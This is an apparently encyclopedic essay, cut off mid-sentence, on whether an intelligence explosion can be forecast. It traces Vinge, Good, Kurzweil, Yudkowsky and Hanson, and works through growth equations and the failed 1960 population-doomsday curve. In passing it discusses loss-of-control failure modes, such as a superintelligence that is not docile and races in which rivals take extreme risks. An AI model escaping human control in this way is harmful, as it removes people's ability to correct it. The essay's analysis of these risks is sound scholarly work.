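# Whether the outcome of an intelligence explosion can be forecast, or only the ways it could fail

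## Where the claim of unpredictability came from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens when people build an AI system that can design a more capable one, which then designs a better one still, and so on. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion that ran its full course would end with a superintelligence, a system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

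Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that our models of the future stop working at an intelligence explosion. He called this point the technological singularity. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Others agree that the details are unpredictable but argue that some general ways for things to go wrong can be foreseen: people could lose control of AI systems, the ability to tell why the systems act as they do, or the chance to undo a mistake. Whether the two positions conflict depends on what "unpredictable" means, and Vinge used the idea in several senses between 1983 and 1998.

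### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" entered this subject through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam paraphrased a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

Ulam's sentence is thin support for the claim. It is a secondhand account of a private conversation about technology in general, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, we would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Yet in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*,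 he still credited von Neumann with the idea that the situation would become unknowable. That goes further than Ulam, who wrote that human affairs could not continue as we know them but didn't say whether anyone could foresee what would replace them.

The idea of machines designing ever better machines comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided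 that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

This argument rests mostly on its definition. Any machine that meets the definition is better than its builders at building machines, so it follows almost directly that an improved successor will exist. Good's assumptions do not determine how large the improvement will be or how long the machine will need to make it. His word "explosion" suggests a speed that he did not derive.

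Two remarks in Good's paper matter more to the question of forecasting than the loop does. The first is that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is an early but narrow claim of unpredictability, since it concerns the engineering principles of machines designed by other machines. The second is his proviso that the machine be docile. Although Good could not guess how the later machines would work, he could name the condition on which the happy outcome rested and so, by implication, the way it might fail. He was not pessimistic about the outcome, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge later complained that Good had captured the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humankind's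 tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

### What Vinge claimed, and when

In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage reproduced in the online entry *Vinge law*, Vinge recalled trying to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge wrote that he had extrapolated technology in a straight line and found himself over an abyss, and he thought the same happens to every writer who imagines minds greater than our own. When people create such minds, he argued, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He added that a bright person like Mark Twain could predict television, but that a dog could never make that kind of extrapolation.

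Vinge had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to the 2001 interview. A short piece in the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Its wording is the most extreme he ever used. He wrote that the transition would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He concluded that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world stays intelligible. In 2001, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, and so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

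Vinge's 1987 passage makes two different claims. One is that extrapolation breaks down and new models must take over, which implies that such models exist and that somebody might find them. The other is that the world passes far beyond our understanding, in which case there may be no models we could use. Much of the later disagreement comes from readers who took up one claim and ignored the other.

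Campbell's letter described a difficulty in writing scenes. A novelist has to show what the superhuman character notices, what it says next, and which plan it chooses and why, and nobody can do this convincingly for a mind much better than their own. But a writer who cannot script the conversation may still have grounds for an opinion on broader questions, such as whether the humans in the story remain in charge. The experience of science-fiction writers is therefore decent evidence that we cannot predict the particulars of what a superhuman mind would do, but much weaker evidence that we cannot predict anything broader.

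Vinge's fullest statement is the 1993 essay he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, so he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to be quick, and argued by analogy that natural selection tests adaptations by letting animals live or die, while humans can run the test in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap of the same order between the new era and ours. He reported that "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out what technology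 will do, felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Yet the same essay contains many forecasts. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher kinds of work before the event, until true technological unemployment arrived. He expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it. He thought governments would fail to forbid the technology, because each advance gives such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. He also thought the best guesses about the world afterwards would come from thinking about "strong superhumanity", meaning minds that differ from ours in kind as well as in speed. This implies that he believed something could be known about that world.

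### Kurzweil's curves and the three schools

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses Vinge's word "singularity" for an event he considers quite foreseeable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He plots how much computation a fixed sum of money buys, observes that the growth has stayed close to exponential through several changes of hardware, and extends the line to find the year it crosses a chosen threshold.

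Vinge also based his window of 2005 to 2030 on the hardware curve, and he could have accepted Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. They disagree about whether the curve can be extrapolated beyond that point. Kurzweil extends it to forecast what happens in 2045. Vinge thinks it summarises what human engineers have achieved, so it stops being a guide once the engineers are no longer human. Kurzweil's 2045 falls sixteen years after his date for human-level AI, well inside the period where Vinge distrusts extrapolation.

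In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept mixing up different views of the technological singularity. He separated these views into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict with fair precision when key technologies will arrive. |
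| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the present. | Only an equally smart mind could know what such a mind would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build the technology that makes minds smarter, which closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away, because each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and it ends in superintelligence. |

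The core claims are compatible, since change can be accelerating, smarter minds can accelerate it further, and the result can be very strange. But the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because it requires predicting what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because minds that think at the speed of transistors would make progress far faster than the human researchers who set the trend.

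Yudkowsky did not spell out how the strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims conflict. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim is that a feedback loop will carry AI rapidly upward until it approaches physical limits. This forecasts both a speed and an outcome, mostly for the period after the first smarter-than-human mind. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, as the strong Event Horizon claim holds, nobody can justify the forecast. So a reader who finds a confident date, a runaway feedback loop and an unknowable future in one paragraph can infer that the writer has borrowed strong claims from people who disagree. Yudkowsky regarded the Event Horizon thesis as the original meaning of "singularity". *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* divides the meanings along similar lines, with Kurzweil's 2005 book under accelerating change and Vinge's 1993 essay under limits on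 prediction.

### The 1998 exchange

Nine years before that essay, the economist Robin Hanson organized a discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity, because he thought conversations about it ranged too widely for anyone to examine it. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September, anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge noted with interest that these commentators most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas in his earlier conversations the most frequent criticism had been doubt that anyone could build a machine with a mind equal to a human's.

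The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims in the word "singularity". The first is that technological progress becomes extremely fast (verticality), the second that someone creates a superhuman intellect (superintelligence), and the third that nobody can know what comes afterwards (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to hold all three, but each can be true without the others. Bostrom asked whether it would count as a singularity if progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen the result rather well. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people stop talking past one another.

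Bostrom objected that Unpredictability implies we cannot know what the world will be like after an intelligence explosion, which is a stronger claim than that we know little about it. If we could not know, we would have no reason to try to make the explosion go well, because we could not anticipate how anything we do now would affect that world. Bostrom thought we could anticipate some of the effects. He offered some predictions and sketched a "track hypothesis", on which the values of the people who build the first superintelligence largely determine what the world becomes.

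The argument about steering does not refute the claim of unpredictability, because a discouraging claim can still be true. But anyone who holds that nothing can be known about the later world, and still urges caution, research or a slower pace for its sake, has to explain what that advice is based on. Vinge was in this position. He had written in 1993 that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and he told Hanson that if takeoff turned out to be slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

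Hanson saw the usual fog of possibilities getting thicker ahead, with no sharp horizon. He also objected to the effect of the word "unknowable" on other people. He wrote that it had become a mental block that kept a great many smart people from thinking past a certain point, and that some of Vinge's admirers even rebuked anyone who tried. He quoted Anders Sandberg, another participant, who had compared calling the future unknowable to the way believers end a discussion by calling something the will of God. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

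The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what it means to predict something. Prediction seldom means certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available evidence justified a very high probability that he would. On Nielsen's account, an event is predictable to the degree that we have reason to give different probabilities to different outcomes, and ruling out some futures already counts as progress. The claim that the world after superintelligence is wholly unpredictable is therefore extraordinary, because it implies that no evidence available today should shift our odds between any two versions of that world.

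In his replies, Vinge dropped the claim of unpredictability and kept two points: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He explained the singularity metaphor as "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed, and denied that it implies anything infinite. He judged what he called the mild form of the claim, that a superhuman world would be less knowable than earlier ones, "still very credible". Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this.

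He kept the strong form only as an intuition, and a weaker one than before. He said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, with a vast unconscious apparatus beneath it that supplied extraordinarily good "intuition". He found such a creature fairly easy to imagine. On the mailing list he also ranked scenarios by likelihood. He put a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely fast one, first, followed by no singularity at all because people fail to manage the complexity of software. He called the exercise foolish, but he still judged some scenarios more likely than others, which is all that Nielsen asked for, at least for the takeoff itself.

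Two claims in the exchange need separate names. The strong unpredictability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence. The weak unpredictability claim is that this world is harder to foresee than the results of earlier technologies. Vinge defended the weak claim and admitted that he leaned towards the strong one. His critics attacked the strong claim and mostly conceded the weak one. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the list, found it "hard to object much" to the milder wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become unimaginable to us over a billion years, and that Vinge's radical step was to fit the change into a few years. Vinge would not elaborate much on that, and a little over a week later Hanson gave up. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big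 changes will come when we get superhumans".

### Five things one might forecast

Much of the confusion in this history comes from people asking whether the future is predictable without saying which feature of it they mean. People can try to forecast at least five features, and success with one implies little about the others.

1. *A date*, the time at which a stated event happens. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.
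2. *A speed*, such as how long takeoff lasts. Vinge wrote in 1993 of a new era within a month or two of the event, or even a day or two. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 exchange, thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and predicted a "Surge" instead of a singularity.
3. *A path*, the sequence of events. In his 1998 replies Vinge imagined two states with rival military programmes, each spying on the other and each convinced that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins for good, until the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take very big chances.
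4. *An end state*, the condition in which the process finishes. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
5. *A failure mode*, a general way in which things go wrong, described without the particular events that produce it. Good's proviso supplies one if we negate it: the machine is not docile, and people cannot keep it under control.

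The effects of an event can be predictable even when its timing is not. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. It is physically impossible to predict when the bomb will explode, but the general effects of a nuclear explosion are still known.

A path is the most fragile of the five because it consists of many events, and each added detail could be wrong. Vinge's arms race will almost certainly never happen as he told it. If we remove the two states, the spies and the final hours, we are left with a failure mode in which rivals who fear coming second take risks that none of them would take alone. This could happen between companies as easily as between armies, through events that Vinge never imagined. A failure mode is more robust than a story but much less informative, and we can't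 use it to predict when the failure will happen.

The strong claim does not affect all five equally. It allows a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because it covers only what comes after, so Vinge could predict an arrival between 2005 and 2030 without contradicting himself. It rules out knowing the end state, the later part of any path, and any failure that appears only once superintelligence exists. Good's proviso directly challenges the claim on such failures, but only in a limited way. He made a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what follows if a stated condition holds, and gave no probability for the condition.

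## Why trends may stop being a guide once AI improves AI

Vinge distrusted technology curves beyond the point where human engineers stop producing the advances they track. There is also a mathematical reason to distrust them earlier, once AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. Small differences in how strongly each improvement contributes to the next then lead to very different futures, and it is hard to tell from early data which one to expect.

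### The growth equation

AI companies already use AI systems to write code for new models and to run experiments on how to train them. A better system does this research better, which closes the loop that Good described. Economists typically describe such a feedback loop with the equation

$$dA/dt = kA^r$$

where A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into the speed of progress, and it determines the shape of the curve:

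- If r is exactly 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress. Growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed. Capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a definite date.

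To find that date, put everything that involves A on one side, which gives $A^{-r}\,dA = k\,dt$, and integrate from a starting capability of 1. For r above 1 the result is

$$1/A^{r-1} = 1 - (r-1)kt$$

As A grows towards infinity, the left side shrinks to zero. The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $t^* = 1/((r-1)k)$, which is the date of the singularity.

Suppose that capability starts at 1 and that k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693 a year, so that the exponential curve doubles every year. Three values of r then give these levels of capability:

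| Years elapsed | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 368 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |

The r = 1.2 curve becomes infinite after 7.2 years. Its first doubling takes about eleven months and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

After one year the curves are only about 5 percent apart, so we could not tell which one we are on using a measure of capability with a 10 percent error. We could by the third year, but by then more than a third of the time until the singularity has passed if r is 1.2. Knowing that r is above 1 also isn't enough to forecast a date, because halving the distance between r and 1 doubles the time until the singularity. It comes after 14.4 years if r is 1.1 and after 3.6 years if r is 1.4.

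*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, uses a growth model by the economist Charles Jones to show how r for AI research would depend on two opposing effects. In Jones's model, the speed of progress is proportional to $L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$, where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is positive, because people find the easier ideas first. If AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they turn computing power into work, research labour rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives r = 1 + λ − β.

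So r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Growth can still run away as ideas get harder to find, provided that the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The paper offers no values of λ and β for AI research, and it warns that when r is close to 1, our rough and noisy measurements will hardly show whether it is above or below. It also points out that a runaway in efficiency would be an explosion in the amount of labour, which differs from an explosion in intelligence.

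### When different minds produce the trend

The worked example assumes that k and r stay fixed. A trend can also fail because the process that generates it changes. For example, unemployment and inflation once appeared to trade off along a stable line, the Phillips curve, but the data came from a period when the American central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank gave that up to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that to forecast what happens under a new policy, we need a model of whatever stays the same when the policy changes.

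In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) applies this to Moore's law. He recalls asking Kurzweil why his graph kept the same pace even after a thousand-dollar computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the minds improving them got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He sees Moore's law as the rate at which human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, solved a series of problems, and argues that engineers who thought faster should solve them faster.

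Yudkowsky offers a deliberately naive calculation, which assumes that chip speeds double every 18 months and that the researchers themselves run on the chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, but he thinks they are no cruder than Kurzweil's extrapolation, and that both the calculation and any reasonable model of chip design imply faster progress than the old curve. He also imagines minds a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and asks whether anyone would still expect them to need 18 months for the next generation of chips.

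Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning. In 2008 blog posts that Yudkowsky quotes at length, he argued that people who forecast from the inner details of a case are seriously biased, because errors accumulate with every detail. He preferred to use the very long-run record of growth, which shows steady growth interrupted by rare jumps to a faster mode. These jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. From their statistics, he estimated that we are perhaps overdue for another jump and would be substantially overdue in a century. He thought the transition would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubles every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now.

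Hanson also expects the present trend to break dramatically. He thinks the breaks form a pattern that we can extrapolate, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that only a causal model of how minds produce technology would still hold if those minds changed. Hanson's main objection to such models is that anyone can invent abstractions like "difficulty" or "optimization power", and that we should first see them work on nearby cases where we have plenty of data.

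Yudkowsky replied that people who appeal to the historical record choose different records. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses farming and industry, and another commentator put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which has a success rate of zero. Experiments show that people estimate when they will finish a task, such as Christmas shopping, more accurately by comparing it with past cases than by planning it in detail. But this year's shopping is very like last year's, and Yudkowsky expects the method to do worse on a new case that differs from past cases more than they differ from one another. He also complained that Hanson's scenario, an economy of copied human minds, left out minds that are larger, faster or better designed. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean considering it negligible, since every model leaves out something important.

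The Lucas critique is a better argument against extending Moore's law past a change in the engineers than for any particular replacement. Yudkowsky also claims that progress would speed up a great deal, but that depends on how much the engineers' thinking limited the pace, rather than the time needed to build chip factories or run physical experiments. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, claims only a vague qualitative prediction, and lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we probably can't know. Hanson's alternative gives numbers, but they rest on four transitions with very different causes, and one unusual case would be enough to spoil the pattern.

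### Progress in rounds

In the growth equation, feedback is continuous, so each improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a company trains a system, the system helps with research for some months, and then a successor replaces it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what happens to the singularity when feedback arrives in rounds like these. Its central quantity is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved successor it helps build.

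If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If the r = 1.2 example runs in rounds of exactly one year, with each year's progress determined by capability at its start, capability reaches 137 after seven years, compared with 44 million in the continuous version. The exponential case also drops, from 128 to 40, because growth is slower when it compounds once a year than when it compounds continuously. The r = 1.2 process then leads the exponential one by a factor of about 3.4, compared with more than 300,000 in the continuous version.

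To reach infinity in a finite time, the process must pass through infinitely many rounds, so the rounds have to get shorter fast enough for their total time to stay finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, so the singularity never arrives. The size of each improvement matters little, as long as the improvements also add up without limit. In one of the paper's examples, every round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value, but there is no singularity because the nth round takes 1/n of a year. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability, but it takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year, which is short enough to produce a singularity.

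According to the paper, generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and training a better model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software scaffolding around itself in seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so the gains probably run out quickly. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, growth would speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a very fast exponential, and then level off as capability nears some ceiling. So by default, this model produces a period of faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, whereas the standard equation produces a singularity for every r above 1.

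This removes one possible argument for the strong unpredictability claim, namely that a curve that reaches infinity on some date has no value for the day after, which looks like a mathematical version of Vinge's opaque wall. That problem doesn't arise if the curve stays finite, and if we knew the minimum length of a round, we could calculate the maximum number of AI generations that fit into a year. We could also track generation times, which the paper suggests requiring the leading companies to report.

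Ruling out a singularity helps less in practice than it may seem, because a process without one can still grow too fast for us to keep up. With r = 2, k = 1, a starting capability of 1 again and rounds fixed at a year, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million, and passes 10 trillion after the sixth round. Hardly anyone in the field thought that capability would literally become infinite, as the paper acknowledges, so the absence of a singularity is little guide to how much time people would have to react. Even a tenfold speed-up of research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

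We also can't determine the outcome from incoming data. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Under the standard equation, this pattern implies a singularity, but it is equally compatible with growth that never reaches one. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, and strong growth in one period can make up for weak growth in another. The paper concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

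Whether a trend goes to infinity can also depend on the choice of measure. When a system becomes perfectly reliable, the average time it runs between mistakes goes to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent. A singularity on a graph may therefore mean only that a system has mastered one kind of task.

### The population singularity of November 2026

One famous extrapolation of this type has now run its full course. In Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals mostly compete, so crowding slows their growth, but that people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might grow faster. The best fit was

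$$N = 1.79 \times 10^{11} / (2026.87 - t)^{0.99}$$

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the growth equation this is an r of about 2. The typical deviation from the data was 7 percent, and the curve became infinite in 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. The decimal falls in mid-November, and the paper's full title names Friday, 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke.

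The day has passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula gives about 3.6 billion for 1975, when the true figure was 4 billion, and about 50 billion for 2023, when it was 8.06 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s. The underlying process had changed before either date. Cohen puts the peak of the population growth rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*. Because the population was then ahead of the curve, the totals still seemed to fit the formula long after growth had stopped accelerating. As late as 1987, *Science* ran a piece titled "World Population: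 Still Ahead of Schedule", according to a publication list on the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby's website.

Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility the curve left out. This is a good example of what Lucas had in mind, since the curve was fitted to how people had behaved, and their behaviour changed. *1960*, an essay on the same curve, adds that population can at most double each generation, even in ideal conditions. Human generations take decades and can't keep getting shorter, so the singularity was impossible from the start, however well the curve fitted.

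Better data have also weakened the impression that a single law held for two thousand years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that the steep curve, which points to a singularity in 2030, fits only the years from 1700 to 2000. Earlier data follow a slower curve that becomes infinite in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their formula and the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years. On Yakovenko's fit, someone extrapolating in 1700 would have predicted a date eleven centuries too late. Even the data from the later period don't determine the date very tightly. Yakovenko reports an earlier study that assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found a matching exponent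 for each (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14).

The subtitle of von Foerster's 1960 paper predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. That condition did not hold, so it would be unfair to count the paper simply as a failed prophecy. Von Foerster and his coauthors also discussed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep the population level by limiting births. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from that discussion that von Foerster never expected doomsday in 2026. The fit did support the conclusion that something would have to end the pattern by about 2027. It didn't show what that would be, and people who expected famine or suffocating crowds were wrong.

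### Are the growth assumptions justified?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the population curve to warn against extrapolating fast growth in AI. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim whose defenders have not supplied the extraordinary evidence it needs, though he doesn't say it is physically impossible. To show how strong the claim can be, he cites a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

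Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law held only because the industry added more labour and capital. Thorstad expects AI research to become less productive too, whether humans or AIs do it, because researchers in any field make the easy discoveries first. He argues that even a slow decline would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

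The formula r = 1 + λ − β already includes this compounding, in β, and r can still be above 1, as Thorstad's own figures for chips show. If transistor counts double every two years, they rise about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Sustaining that growth took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, so β is about a fifth of λ. If the research workforce had grown as fast as transistor counts, r would have been well above 1 (about 1.8 if λ is 1). Yudkowsky had already argued more generally that a difficulty curve steep enough to prevent a runaway would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have kept up exponential progress. He also argued that it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly got much harder to improve just as AI took over the work.

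This calculation does not estimate r for AI research, because it concerns chips, counts only the workforce, and assumes that doubling the transistors would double the research done. Thorstad argues separately against that last assumption. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

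Part of this argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent improve exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth but can't create or remove a singularity. This reply doesn't answer Thorstad's question about meaning. If nobody can say what "a thousand times more intelligent" means, it is hard to assess a forecast that AI will reach that level, or the claim that reaching it would give a machine enormous power.

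Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks and physical limits. If we can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster, and new chip factories, energy supplies and mines take time to build. Forethought's paper agrees that limits of this sort would stop any real explosion. The dispute is over where the limits lie, and if they are far above human ability, most of what worries people could still happen. A bottleneck that held research to ten times its present speed would prevent a singularity, but each year would still bring a decade of progress at today's pace. Bottlenecks are therefore a reason to doubt extreme forecasts of the end state, but a much weaker reason to doubt that progress will outpace the trend for a few years, which Thorstad doesn't rule out.

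Thorstad's objection to the evidence is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this example comes from one moment early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and doesn't show whether returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He is right, but falling research productivity in today's fields is equally weak evidence that returns to AI research will stay too low for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad thinks we should assign a low probability to an explosion until someone produces better evidence. Forethought's paper would treat measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below it as limited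 evidence against, and would also track how far and how fast generation times are falling.

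## How forecasts and measured trends have held up

Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would. It is too early to call Vinge or Kurzweil wrong, since Vinge's window runs to 2030 and Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They argued that there are strong theoretical reasons to expect such predictions to be poor, and they found that experts contradicted one another. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala took to mark experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and Good and Kurzweil appeared in both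 the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. Of those by people working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 54 percent put AI 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group put AI more than 75 years away. With dates this far apart, most of the predictions must be wrong whenever AI arrives. The groups might differ because people in the field know something others don't, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to go to work on it.

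These predictions were mostly opinions. Since 2025, forecasters have also had measured trends to extrapolate, and we can check whether those trends have continued.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. We can write the curve as

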